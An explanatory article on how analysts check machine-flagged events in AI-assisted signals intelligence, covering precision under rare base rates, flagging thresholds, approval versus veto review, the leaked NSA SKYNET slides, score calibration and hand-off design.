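# How analysts validate machine-flagged events in AI-assisted signals intelligence

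## Signals intelligence, automatic flagging and the analyst's task

Signals intelligence (SIGINT) is intelligence drawn from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions, such as those from radars and weapons systems. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) produces it for policy makers and the armed forces. According to NSA's *Signals Intelligence (SIGINT) Overview*, the agency may gather information only about international terrorists and foreign powers, organisations or persons.

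Communications include phone calls, emails and search engine queries. Each has content and metadata. For a phone call, the content is what the callers said, and the metadata is the two numbers, the time and the duration. A radar pulse carries no message, but its form can reveal what equipment sent it. NSA's *Technical Signals Intelligence* describes the work done with such signals, which begins with identifying foreign weapons, air and space systems. This work supports military operations and the design of American and allied weapons.

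Agencies intercept far more than their staff can examine, partly because of how networks carry traffic. The National Academy of Sciences' *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015) explains that modern networks pack messages from many senders into one channel, so a collector can seldom tap a single person's line. A machine has to look at every item that passes, if only to find out that it is irrelevant. Staffing is another constraint. Mark Segal, speaking as head of NSA's research directorate, said in GovernmentCIO Media & Research's *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis* that the amount of data to sort was rising "pretty dramatically" while the number of people looking at it stayed "pretty constant".

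Software therefore makes the first selection. A flagged event is a signal, message, emitter or phone identifier that software has marked as likely to matter. The analyst then checks whether the event is what the software marked it as, which is called validation. An operator does the same job live at a sensor.

### One phone call, from cable to report

The committee divides NSA's signals intelligence into five steps: extracting data from signals, filtering the data, storing what remains, analysing it and disseminating the results. Automatic flagging adds steps in the middle of this process.

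Collection starts at a fibre or a radio link. Equipment turns the signal into a digital stream and unpacks the layers of network protocol to extract separate items, in this case the call's audio and metadata. Detecting a digital call involves little more than this, but detecting radar is harder because the receiver must first pick faint pulses out of noise.

A filter then compares the item with a "discriminant", a precise description of what to keep. One of the committee's examples is "all telephone calls from France to Yemen". A matching call goes into a database. Items that match nothing disappear within minutes or hours, and because no analyst can go back to them later, mistakes at this stage are the hardest in the chain to correct.

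Next, software transcribes the stored call and, if necessary, translates it so that people can search the text. According to Segal, an analyst can then find a clip by entering a few keywords instead of listening to thousands of hours of audio. Errors introduced at this stage carry through to every later step. If the software transcribes a name incorrectly, a search for that name will not find the call. For a radar signal, this is the stage at which software classifies the signal by measuring properties such as frequency, pulse length and the interval between pulses, and comparing them with a library of known emitters.

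A model then scores the call for how likely it is to matter. If the score exceeds a set threshold, the software flags the call and passes it to a person (the hand-off). The committee's scheme has no separate step for scoring or flagging. Its nearest equivalent is the "standing query", a daily search that requires special approval and reports new events connected with an analyst's active targets.

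In the committee's account, a counterterrorism analyst generally starts from a "seed", an identifier such as a phone number that earlier intelligence has tied to a possible threat. The analyst queries the databases for everyone in contact with the seed, reads or listens to content where it exists, consults other databases and keeps the evidence in a separate working store. With automatic flagging, the software may instead propose the seed, and the analyst has to decide whether it qualifies as one.

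If the analyst validates the flagged event, they write a report for other analysts or policy makers. The report normally hides the identity of any American in it until a reader asks for the name and gives a valid reason.

### What a flag means

Agencies use several kinds of software to produce flags, and an analyst must know which kind produced a flag to know what to check.

A fixed rule flags an item that meets a stated condition, such as a call involving a listed number or a text containing a listed word. The committee's example of a word is "sarin", the nerve agent. The condition has nearly always been met when such a flag appears, but the flag may still be worthless, because chemistry students look up sarin too. The committee also invented call records to show what a database might hold, and in one of them the caller was probably ordering a pizza. If that caller's number had been on a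 list, a rule would have flagged the call. Rules also go out of date, because some targets change phones to avoid tracking. The analyst therefore mostly checks whether a rule-based flag is relevant and whether the number still belongs to the person on the list.

A trained classifier flags items without a stated condition. Segal described how NSA has built such classifiers for documents. A trained person reads a subset and marks which are important, a model learns from those decisions, and the model then sorts a much larger collection. A flag means that the new document resembles the ones the person marked as important, but it doesn't show in what respect. Segal also warned that a model given data unlike its training data "will behave in unpredictable ways", and a target who changes habits produces such data.

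Language models can summarise intercepts or rank them by urgency. The analyst may then receive a statement such as "the caller is arranging a delivery for Thursday", which claims much more than a keyword match and can be false in more ways. The model may have misread the call or added a detail that nobody mentioned. In *AI Collaboration & Partnership*, a 2025 issue of NSA's research journal The Next Wave, Mammen, Kline and Wall say the danger lies in "unchecked user trust", above all where a correct answer is imperative.

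In the same issue, NSA researchers and outside partners examine one source of error in systems that search a collection for relevant passages and then have a language model write an answer from them. They ran 120 questions through two kinds of search, one by meaning and an older one by word matching, on a collection of almost 11 million web pages. GPT-4o wrote a summary from the 20 best passages each search returned, then compared the two summaries for each question. It preferred the summary from the search by meaning for 56 questions and the one from word matching for 22, with 42 ties. (GPT-4o tended to favour whichever summary came first, so the researchers counted a win only when it chose the same summary in both orders.) The questions were of the type "dog age by teeth", so the figures do not transfer to intercepted conversations. Summaries of intercepts would still depend on the search,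 because a summary cannot include a passage that the search failed to find, and it will read just as smoothly without it. As a partial remedy, the researchers extract the factual assertions from the source documents and from the generated text and compare the two, which can expose statements that have no source.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Each item that flagging software examines has one of four outcomes, whatever the type of software. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 signals, of which 20 are truly of interest.

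| | Software flags it | Software does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of interest | 16 hits | 4 misses | 20 |
| Not of interest | 49 false alarms | 931 correct rejections | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all examined items that are of interest, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The miss rate is the share of items of interest that the software fails to flag, here 4 in 20, or 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of items not of interest that it flags, here 49 in 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged events that are of interest, here 16 in 65, or about 25%.

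The false alarm rate and precision both depend on the same 49 mistakes but give very different impressions. An engineer can truthfully report that the software wrongly flags only one uninteresting signal in twenty, while the analyst who opens the flags finds that three out of four are worthless. Overall accuracy is even more misleading, because the software in the table classifies 947 of 1,000 signals correctly, and software that never flagged anything would classify 980 correctly.

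An analyst who reviews every flag sees 65 signals and can calculate the precision from them. The four misses are among the 935 unflagged signals that nobody opens, so the analyst cannot calculate the miss rate from ordinary review, however careful it is.

### Approval, veto and audit

Officials and vendors often assure people that there is a "human in the loop". The phrase covers at least three arrangements, which differ most in what happens when the human does nothing.

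Under prior approval, a person must accept a flagged event before it leads to any report or action. Under a veto, the event goes forward unless a person stops it in time; military writers often call this "human on the loop". Under audit, the event goes forward at once and a person examines the record afterwards, perhaps only a sample of it.

Suppose the analyst in the example has time to check 40 of the 65 flagged events, taken in no particular order. With prior approval, the other 25 wait, and about 6 of them are real. With a veto, those 25 go through unexamined, and about 19 are false alarms. With audit, all 65 go through, including all 49 false alarms, and the analyst discovers some of the errors later. Even with the same software and analyst, a shortage of time causes delay under prior approval and errors under a veto. Audit can improve the next batch of flags but can't help a person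 the agency has already acted against.

The National Academy committee documented both prior approval and audit at NSA. Under the programme that then collected Americans' phone records in bulk, an analyst could query a number only on a "reasonable and articulable suspicion" that it was linked to a foreign terrorist organisation. NSA also logged the queries, and its staff reviewed the logs by hand. These controls governed who could look at the data and why. They did not test whether machine flags were correct, so an agency could follow them fully and still act on incorrect flags.

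The phrase has another use even within NSA's own journal. The paper on the search experiment describes a prototype for "human-in-the-loop classification" of intelligence reports, in which a language model consults the classification guidance and proposes a result. Classification there apparently means a document's secrecy marking, not judging intercepts.

### What the NSA has made public

NSA has acknowledged using AI in signals intelligence for some years. In September 2023, General Paul Nakasone, then its director, told a conference that the agency used AI "primarily within our signals intelligence mission" (Defense One, *NSA ‘recently completed’ AI strategic study, director says*, 2023). He said NSA had just finished a roadmap for AI and machine learning, but gave little detail about the roadmap or how the agency used AI.

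David Imbordino, who heads NSA's cybersecurity directorate, made the most direct public statement about triage, the quick sorting of items by urgency, at the same annual conference in September 2026. He said the agency was looking at "how to use an AI where we could triage so much more", according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. "Volume has always been a problem," he said. He expected that analysts would soon use AI to evaluate scattered pieces of information much faster than current methods, which can take days or weeks. He was describing a plan, and did not name a system in use or explain how analysts would check what the AI selected. His directorate collects intelligence as well as defending networks, so his remarks are relevant to signals intelligence, but he was not speaking for all signals intelligence work.

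The two statements are compatible. "AI" in 2023 could mean transcription software and document classifiers like those Segal described, while the triage of 2026 may well involve language models, since the agency's deputy director had said a few weeks earlier that it wanted access to a wide range of models. The National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019) had already sketched a future in which software would learn from analysts' relevance ratings, bring them material they had not asked for and draft their reports for review. It still left judgements to people where uncertainty and risk were high.

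In *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, Matishak (2026) cites anonymous sources who said the NSA's director had started a 30-day period for replacing the agency's directorates with five centres, one of them devoted to AI. This suggests that AI is a priority for the agency, but it does not show how analysts validate flagged events.

### Why the measurements come from elsewhere

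Segal said that NSA's pilot studies of its tools include a quantitative test of effectiveness, and that researchers refine what works and ask why the rest failed. The results stay secret because a target could use published miss rates to choose a type of signal that the software often misses. A published list of what the software looks for would help a target even more.

Official reviews have added little public information. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *DoD IG and NSA IG Announce a Joint Evaluation* (2021) promised a study of how NSA was integrating AI into signals intelligence operations. The public page for the finished study, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), lists it as classified and gives no findings, only a link to a copy in a reading room. The NSA Office of the Inspector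 General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) gives one sentence of results from a later audit of NSA's efforts to improve collection and analysis with AI, stating that the governance structure is still evolving and that NSA could strengthen its governance and oversight of AI. None of these public documents gives an error rate. Outsiders have to work from leaks, procurement notices and public remarks, as Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* did in November 2026.

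Secrecy is only part of the difficulty, because the agency itself often cannot know whether the software was right. If the software does not flag a call and nothing happens afterwards, the call may have been innocent, or it may have been part of a plan that failed for some other reason.

Measured evidence therefore has to come from naval acoustics, nuclear test monitoring, cybersecurity and medicine, where people do similar work and publish at least some of it. A radiologist who reads breast scans with software that marks suspicious areas is in much the same position as the analyst. Most scans are healthy, the software marks many that are harmless, and the radiologist has to decide which marks to believe. But a biopsy or a later scan usually settles whether the radiologist was right, and the radiologist has no opponent trying to hide the tumour. Cybersecurity analysts do face opponents who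 hide, and they work through queues of automatic alerts that are mostly false. Underwater sound and seismic waves are physical signals in noise, so they are good stand-ins for radar emissions. They are poor stand-ins for conversations, because an analyst may have every word right and still not know what the speakers meant.

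## Choosing how much to flag

Someone has to choose the threshold above which software flags an item. Raising it causes fewer false alarms but more missed targets. Testing the software isn't enough to determine the right threshold, which also depends on how rare the targets are and what the agency does with a flag.

### Precision when targets are rare

Precision follows from the base rate (b), the miss rate (m) and the false alarm rate (f). Of everything the software examines, a share b(1 − m) is of interest and gets a flag, while a share (1 − b)f is not of interest and gets one anyway. So:

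precision = b(1 − m) / (b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f)

For the invented 1,000 signals with 20 of interest, this gives 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.049), or about 25%. If the same software searches a stream in which only one item in 10,000 is of interest, it still misses 20% of those items and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, but precision drops to 0.16%. An analyst would have to open more than 600 flags to find each item of interest.

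Reducing the miss rate barely improves precision. Even if the software caught every item of interest, precision would rise only to 0.2%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.05% would raise it to about 14%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same argument that the false alarm rate is what limits the performance of software that detects break-ins to computer systems. The arithmetic is the same for any search for rare things, including bulk interception.

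### Putting a price on mistakes

Suppose an item has a probability p of being of interest, and a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm. Flagging the item produces a false alarm with probability 1 − p, and leaving it unflagged produces a miss with probability p. Flagging has the lower expected loss whenever p is greater than 1/(1 + k). An agency that considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm should flag any item whose p is above about 9%. If it considers a miss 200 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.5%.

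This rule needs calibrated scores, meaning that of the items scored at 9%, about 9% turn out to be real. Many classifiers produce scores that only put items in order. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, give a version of the rule for raw scores. They assume that the scores of harmless events and of attacks form two bell curves of equal width. The best threshold is then the midpoint between the two averages plus a correction:

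correction = (σ² / d) × ln((1 − b) / (b × k))

σ is the standard deviation of each curve, and d is the distance between their averages. The threshold rises as targets become rarer and falls as misses become more serious. The table applies the formula to 10,000 invented signals, 200 of them of interest, with the averages two standard deviations apart.

| Cost of one miss, in false alarms | Flagged | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision |
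|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 472 | 116 | 84 | 356 | 25% |
| 50 | 1,748 | 169 | 31 | 1,579 | 10% |
| 200 | 3,948 | 191 | 9 | 3,757 | 5% |

The software is equally good in all three rows. In the bottom row, it finds 75 more real events than in the top row and raises about 3,400 more false alarms.

Choosing k is difficult because a missed call may be worthless or may be the only warning of an attack, and nobody can tell which in advance. The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens after the flag. Under prior approval, a false alarm wastes a few minutes of work and takes away some of an innocent person's privacy. Under a veto, that person may lose their liberty or their life. An agency that moves from prior approval to a veto without changing the threshold has, intentionally or not, treated these harms as equal.

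### Analyst hours

The cost rule ignores staffing. Analysts can review every flag only if:

flagged events per day × minutes per event ≤ analysts × minutes each has for review

Suppose the 10,000 signals in the table arrive every day, a check takes six minutes, and 20 analysts each have six hours for checking. Together they can review 1,200 flagged events a day. The threshold in the top row produces far fewer flags than that, but the one in the middle row would require about 29 analysts. If the agency keeps its 20 and raises the threshold until only 1,200 flags remain, it misses 45 real events a day instead of 31. That threshold is right if a miss is about 30 times as bad as a false alarm. The agency's officials may believe a miss is 50 times as bad, but they have too few analysts to use the lower threshold that belief calls for.

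Managers who don't want to raise the threshold can shorten each check, as Israeli officers reportedly did in Gaza, or leave some material unopened, as British agencies have done on a large scale. The Intercept (2016) published leaked documents on PRESTON, a programme that intercepted the communications of people named in warrants. According to a secret study from 2009, PRESTON had collected more than 5 million communications in six months, and nobody had viewed 97% of them. The 3% that was viewed comes to roughly 800 items a day. A report from 2010 warned that MI5, the domestic security service, collected "significantly more than it is able to exploit fully" and might fail to use life-saving intelligence it already held.

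PRESTON took in whatever a suspect sent or received rather than selecting items by a score, so much of the unviewed material may have been trivial. But the problem extended beyond PRESTON. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (2015) reported that analysts at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, sorted items matching known targets' identifiers by likely usefulness and never looked at the vast majority. The committee removed the exact percentage from the public version of its report but called the figure "striking".

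When analysts work matters as well as how many hours they work. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates fraud checks on Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. A bank can hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, and if no analyst has decided by then, the transfer goes through. With one fixed flagging rule, 52% of held transfers went through unreviewed. Moving the same number of analyst hours to the times of day when transfers arrived reduced this to 2%. Intercepts have no such legal deadline, but a call about tomorrow's meeting is of little use after the meeting, so an agency whose total analyst hours seem adequate could still review flags too late.

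### SKYNET and 55 million phones

An NSA presentation from June 2012, leaked by Edward Snowden, gives error rates for one flagging system. The slides, which The Intercept published as *SKYNET* (2015), describe a search for couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders. The SKYNET team looked for phones in Pakistan that behaved like those of a few known couriers, rather than following the contacts of a seed. It scored about 55 million phone identifiers on 80 measures of calling and travel. The signs it looked for included frequent changes of SIM card or handset, a phone that only received calls, and overnight trips (The Intercept, 2015).

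The team's first detector compared each phone with the average courier. Even when it missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged at least 20% of other phones. The team then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its false alarm rate was 0.18% at the same 50% miss rate, and fell to 0.008% after the team added training examples.

A rate of 0.18% produces about 99,000 false alarms among 55 million phones, and a rate of 0.008% produces about 4,400. The presentation gives no estimate of the number of couriers. If there were 100, the software would find 50 of them, and precision would be about 0.05% with the first model and 1.1% with the second. The second model's precision would be around 10% if there were 1,000 couriers and 0.1% if there were only ten.

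At half an hour per phone, one analyst would need about 25 years to check the first model's flags and a little over a year to check the second's.

All of this rests on a weak test. The team had seven known courier phones. It left out one at a time, trained the model on the other six, and checked whether the model could pick out the one left out from among 100,000 randomly chosen phones. A 50% miss rate means the model found three or four of the seven. If it found three, the 95% confidence interval for the share found runs from about 10% to 82%. The false alarm rate is also less certain than it looks, since 0.008% of 100,000 is only eight phones, and the team assumed that every phone in the random sample belonged to someone of no interest.

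The added training examples are also open to doubt. The team collected phone numbers from NSA reports that contained the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. A person whose number appears in such a report isn't necessarily a courier, and travel was one of the things the model was meant to learn about. The model with the extra examples did slightly worse than the one without them on a measure of how near the top of the ranking the held-out couriers came, scoring 1/14 against 1/9.9.

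The team also ranked all 55 million phones by score and counted how many near the top were already under surveillance. It found 6 in the top 100 and 21 in the top 500, where random selection would have found about 0.13 and 0.64. This is the best evidence in the slides that the scores were informative, because it comes from the full population. It is still indirect, because agencies monitor people for many reasons. The Intercept noted that the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's own spy agency and a person described only as "Sikh Extremist". Phone numbers taken from NSA reports are also more likely than others to be under surveillance, so training on them could have raised the count without finding more couriers. The slides don't show whether the other 94 phones in the top 100 were discoveries or mistakes.

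### Ahmad Zaidan

One slide names Ahmad Zaidan, who probably owned the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. Zaidan was Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad and had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times. The slide shows his photograph and a watch list number, labels him a member of al-Qaeda and of the Muslim Brotherhood, and notes that he worked for Al Jazeera.

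Zaidan "absolutely" denied to The Intercept that he belonged to either group. Files from bin Laden's house support his denial about al-Qaeda, since members described him in them as a journalist they were comfortable dealing with. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), he said that he had published his interviews openly and that American officials could have asked him about them at any time.

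Zaidan seems to have been under suspicion before SKYNET scored him. His watch list number suggests that the government already had a file on him, and the NSA declined to explain the basis for it. His high score is easy to understand, because a reporter who travels to meet al-Qaeda members moves much as a courier does. If his denial is true, no sensible change to the threshold would have cleared him, because thousands of lower-scoring phones would have dropped off the list first. Clearing him required knowing what he did for a living, and the slide shows that the analysts knew this. A high score and an existing watch list entry can also look like two separate grounds for suspicion, when both may come from the same reporting trips.

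Zaidan later sued the president and several agencies, arguing that the SKYNET listing made it plausible that he was on a list of people to kill. The court dismissed his claim for lack of standing, meaning he had not shown an injury that would let him sue (Midpage, *Zaidan v. Trump*). It allowed some claims by his co-plaintiff, the journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem, to continue, but an appeals court dismissed those on the same ground in 2021 (Klehm, 2021, *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing*). Neither court decided how the agencies had used the scores.

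### A lead or a verdict

When the technology site Ars Technica examined the slides in 2016, the number of false alarms drew the most attention. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) and Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* repeated the estimate of about 99,000 wrongly labelled people. Both quoted Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, who said there were too few known terrorists to train or test such a model. He added that the results would be worthless if the NSA had trained and tested the model on the same records.

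Ball's point about numbers stands. The point about reused records applies only if the team tested on records it had also used for training, and it left each courier out of training before testing on that courier. The slides are less clear about the 100,000 other phones.

Others replied to the critics that a score need not decide anything. Jim Treinen of the security company ProtectWise told SC Magazine that the algorithm was more likely to have an advisory role, with human analysts making the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so". Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* likewise considered it unlikely that SKYNET chose targets alone, and more likely that its output was one source among several. The ranked list is consistent with this reading, since an analyst who worked through the top 500 phones would have looked at fewer than one in 100,000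 and would never have reached most of the 4,400 false alarms.

A model's flags can be very good leads even when they are far too imprecise to count as proof. With 100 couriers among 55 million phones, a phone picked at random has a 1 in 550,000 chance of belonging to a courier. A phone flagged by the second model has about a 1 in 90 chance, which makes it some 6,000 times better than a random pick as a place to start looking. But treating the flag as proof would be wrong about 89 times out of 90.

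So the dispute is about what happened after the flag, which the slides do not cover. They describe the results as preliminary and include the words "much remains". Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", though he was not describing this system. The Just Security article makes a more useful criticism. Even when a score is only one input, its uncertainty carries into a decision made by many people, and it becomes hard to tell how much weight anyone gave the score. "A human decides" is therefore an incomplete answer to the critics, because that person needs to know that the flag has a 1% chance of being right and needs some way to check whether it is.

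### Reviewers make mistakes too

The calculations so far have assumed that analysts correctly judge every flag they open. Aljumaily and colleagues drop that assumption in their model of cyber defence. Three layers of software monitor a network in which 2% of events are attacks. Together they detect 98.4% of attacks and raise false alarms on 14.3% of harmless events. Analysts recognise 90% of the real attacks among the alerts they review and wrongly accept 5% of the false alarms. The system acts automatically on any alert that nobody reviews.

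| Share of alerts reviewed | Attacks detected | Harmless events acted on |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.971 | 0.126 |
| 25% | 0.959 | 0.109 |
| 100% | 0.885 | 0.007 |

Full review removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also misses some attacks that the software caught, because analysts dismiss one real alert in ten. For 10,000 events with 200 attacks, going from 12% review to full review prevents about 1,165 false alarms but misses about 17 more attacks. Full review is therefore the better policy unless a missed attack is nearly 70 times as bad as a false alarm.

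Aljumaily and colleagues' equations don't support their conclusion that the best share of alerts to review lies somewhere between none and all. Their model picks alerts for review at random, so both detection and false alarms change linearly with the share reviewed. With fixed costs, the best choice is to review either none of the alerts or all of them. An intermediate share could be best if analysts reviewed the doubtful alerts first, and Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that reviewing in order of score would generally do better.

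The result also depends on what happens to unreviewed alerts. Under prior approval, reviewing 12% of the alerts would detect only about 11% of the attacks, and every additional review would help. The warning about losing real events through review therefore applies to veto and audit. Under any of the arrangements, though, the analyst's miss rate adds to the software's, so an agency that has measured only the software does not know how much it misses. The 90% figure is an assumption, and the results come from a simulation with invented detectors.

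### Bands and ranked queues

With a single threshold, an item just above the line gets the same treatment as one far above it, and an item just below gets none. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) used a single threshold in its experiment, but acknowledges that security teams in practice also prioritise alerts, delay investigations and escalate some cases only partly.

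Graded bands build such choices into the system. The Pix simulation has three bands, in which a transfer goes through, waits for an analyst, or is refused. *CORTEX* (2025) describes AACT, a system that learns from analysts' past actions, closes security alerts that look harmless, and escalates critical ones. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course between acting on every signal and ignoring them all. For intercepts, a middle band could mean keeping a phone's records for another week before anyone listens to a call.

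Bands direct analysts to cases where their judgement can change the outcome, but each boundary is a threshold that needs its own estimate of the harm from errors. The lowest band is the riskiest because nobody reviews the signals in it. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) proposes reporting the share of alerts sent to analysts together with the share of attacks dismissed, since neither figure is very informative alone. The paper also reports how often a dismissed alert was harmless, but that figure can mislead when targets are rare. In the invented example of 1,000 signals, 99.6% of the unflagged signals were harmless, but the other 0.4% made up a fifth of all the signals of interest.

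A ranked queue has no fixed threshold. Analysts start with the highest score and continue until they run out of time. In the earlier example, 20 analysts can review 1,200 flags a day. If twice as many signals arrive, a fixed threshold produces 2,400 flags, 310 of them real. In a day, the analysts would find about 155 real events by reviewing these flags in no particular order, or about 250 by reviewing them in order of score. Ranking can also follow filtering. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, describes software that first reduces the queue and then ranks what is left.

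GCHQ has used a list of this kind, although its analysts did much of the ordering. In the second of the two collection methods that the Intelligence and Security Committee examined, computers ran searches that combined several criteria, which lowered the odds of a false match. Analysts saw the results in a table, which the committee compared to a page of search engine results, and chose which items to open. They could not open anything outside the table. Because they chose based on the few details in each row, a poor description could lead them to miss an important call, just as a low score could.

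A queue helps analysts only if it ranks the right events near the top. *CT0* (2026) tested a model on 1.59 million security alerts, combined into 47,064 groups, of which analysts could review about a quarter. The model's ranking placed 6.0% of the attack-related groups in that quarter, compared with 42.4% when ranking by alert counts alone and about 25% expected from choosing at random, so the model had pushed the attacks towards the bottom. It had only the type of alert and rough counts to work with. For analysts working from the top of that queue, the only sign of a problem would have been a long run of false alarms, which they would have expected anyway.

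A model whose top-ranked alerts are almost all worth reviewing may still find only part of what matters. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, compared three models on 74,909 alerts that analysts had already judged. They capped the share of harmless alerts among those selected for review, rather than choosing a score threshold. The strictest cap was 10%. They sorted the alerts into 503 groups with identical features and took each model's top 32 groups. All three models met the 10% cap, with harmless shares of 0%, 0.7% and 4.1%, but they selected almost entirely different groups, and two of the models had none in common.

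About half of those alerts were real threats, which made a 10% cap achievable. In the SKYNET example, with 50 couriers found, the same cap would allow about five false alarms among 55 million phones. There is also reason to be careful with the labels, because the category the alert system had assigned to each alert was enough on its own to predict the analysts' verdicts almost perfectly, and Ghifiardi and Rachman warn that past verdicts may have shaped those categories. The disagreement between the models still matters for signals intelligence, because an analyst with a single queue, even one with few false alarms, cannot see what another model would have put at the top. An agency with two such models could divide its analysts' hours between their queues, but the analysts would get less far down each.

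## Designing the hand-off to the analyst

Software can pass an analyst anything from a bare phone number to a recording with a score, a list of reasons and a written summary. Designers also have to decide when the analyst sees each item, and whether software may close an event before anyone sees it. Even an event near the top of a well-ranked queue can lead to a wrong report if the analyst can't tell why the software ranked it there.

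### What should arrive with a flagged event

An analyst can discover that the software misheard a name or mismeasured a pulse only by checking the raw signal, which is the recording, the message or the radar pulses themselves. But a recording takes time to play and may be in a language the analyst doesn't know, and listening to a call intrudes more on the caller's privacy than reading its metadata. An agency may therefore want the analyst to look at everything else first, and to follow a link to the recording only when the case justifies it.

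A score takes a second to read and helps the analyst decide what to open first. But it doesn't show why the event was flagged, and it misleads an analyst who misunderstands the scale.

The features behind the score are the measurements that raised it most. For a suspected courier's phone, they might be frequent changes of SIM card and overnight trips. The analyst can use them to decide which innocent explanations to look into, such as a reporter's travels. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), an Alan Turing Institute study commissioned by GCHQ and Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, mentions two techniques for identifying these features, LIME and SHAP. Both estimate how much each feature contributed to an output. The list of features can be accurate even when the score is wrong, because a reporter's overnight trips can also raise the score.

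Long lists of features can do harm. *Explain Your Move* (2019) compared three methods of highlighting the pieces that mattered to a chess program. Forty chess players attempted fifteen puzzles, some of them with highlighting. The most helpful method picked out pieces relevant to the particular move. Another often confused the players because it highlighted several pieces that had nothing to do with the tactic. An analyst reviewing a phone that SKYNET flagged would probably gain more from the three or four measures that set it apart than from all 80.

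Showing the nearest known examples lets an analyst compare cases directly, for instance by laying a new radar signal over the closest recordings in the library. People find this easier than weighing coefficients. However, a search for the nearest example always returns something, however distant, so the display needs to show the distance too. Examples can also be mislabeled, as some of those added to SKYNET's training data may have been.

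The model's alternative labels matter most when the top two are close. An analyst will read "air-defence radar" differently if "weather radar" was a close second. Some evidence suggests that a short list can work better than a single answer. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues had 1,600 people play a game about fighting wildfires. Players whose choices were narrowed by an AI system did about 30% better than people playing alone, and over 2% better than the AI agent the system used. But the game has a fixed set of moves, while a radar may be new to the library. No label on the list would then be correct, so the analyst also needs a "none of these" option.

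Provenance is the record of which sensor, model and person produced each part of the finding. An analyst can use it to see, for example, that a high score and a watch list entry both come from the same trips. Hughes and colleagues would also give analysts the model's error rates at different thresholds and the origin of its training data. A full record is long, and parts of it may reveal a source the analyst isn't cleared to know about. The agency can replace those parts with a marker that still shows whether two items share a source.

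### What a score of 0.9 means

If a model is calibrated, about 900 of every 1,000 events it scores at 0.9 should be real. A model can be calibrated in the laboratory but not in use, because developers often train on a collection with a far higher proportion of real targets than the live stream. The table shows what happens when a model calibrated on a collection in which half the items are real is used on a stream in which 2% are. The figures are invented, and they assume that real and false items each look the same in the stream as in the collection.

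| Score | Real events per 1,000 with this score, test collection | Real events per 1,000 with this score, live stream |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 990 | 669 |
| 0.9 | 900 | 155 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 2 |

The last column comes from converting each score to odds and dividing by 49, because the odds that an item is real are 1 to 1 in the test collection but 1 to 49 in the stream. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in the collection and 9 to 49 in the stream, which is a probability of about 15.5%.

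The events are in the same order in both columns, so a ranked queue would not change. The harm comes from reading the score as a probability. An analyst who takes 0.9 to mean nine chances in ten will accept thin evidence for an event that is probably a false alarm. A manager who wants to flag everything with at least a 9% chance of being real, and sets the threshold at 0.09, will get far too many flags, because the right threshold for this stream is about 0.83.

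Engineers can correct the scores by fitting a curve that maps each raw score to the share of events that proved real. They need enough analyst verdicts to fit it reliably. If analysts have checked 20 events scored at 0.9 and found 16 real, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. The correction also becomes less accurate over time. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which 91% of machine-learning models got worse as incoming data drifted away from the training data.

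Good calibration alone doesn't make a score useful either. If 2% of the items in the stream were real events, a model that scored every item at 0.02 would be perfectly calibrated, but the analyst couldn't use its scores to tell which items were more likely to be real.

### Displays that connect the score to a decision

Even with a calibrated score, the analyst still has to work out what to do at, say, 0.3. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* proposes a display for security alerts that shows a calibrated score, a rough category of uncertainty and a recommendation, based on the assumption that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

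The test of the new display used fixed rules in place of analysts. The rule for an uncalibrated score was to escalate anything at 0.7 or above, and the rule for the new display was to escalate anything above 0.09. On a standard set of network records, switching from the first rule to the second reduced one detector's missed attacks from 27,509 to 77 and raised its false alarms from 7,681 to 18,007. The other detector tested showed the same pattern.

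Much of this improvement probably came from the lower threshold. When the researchers raised the threshold on calibrated scores, losses rose rapidly. They did not test raw scores at a threshold of 0.09, so it is unclear how much calibration added. The uncertainty category added nothing. It was meant to rescue doubtful alerts that fell below the threshold, but it covered only scores between 0.45 and 0.55, which were already far above it.

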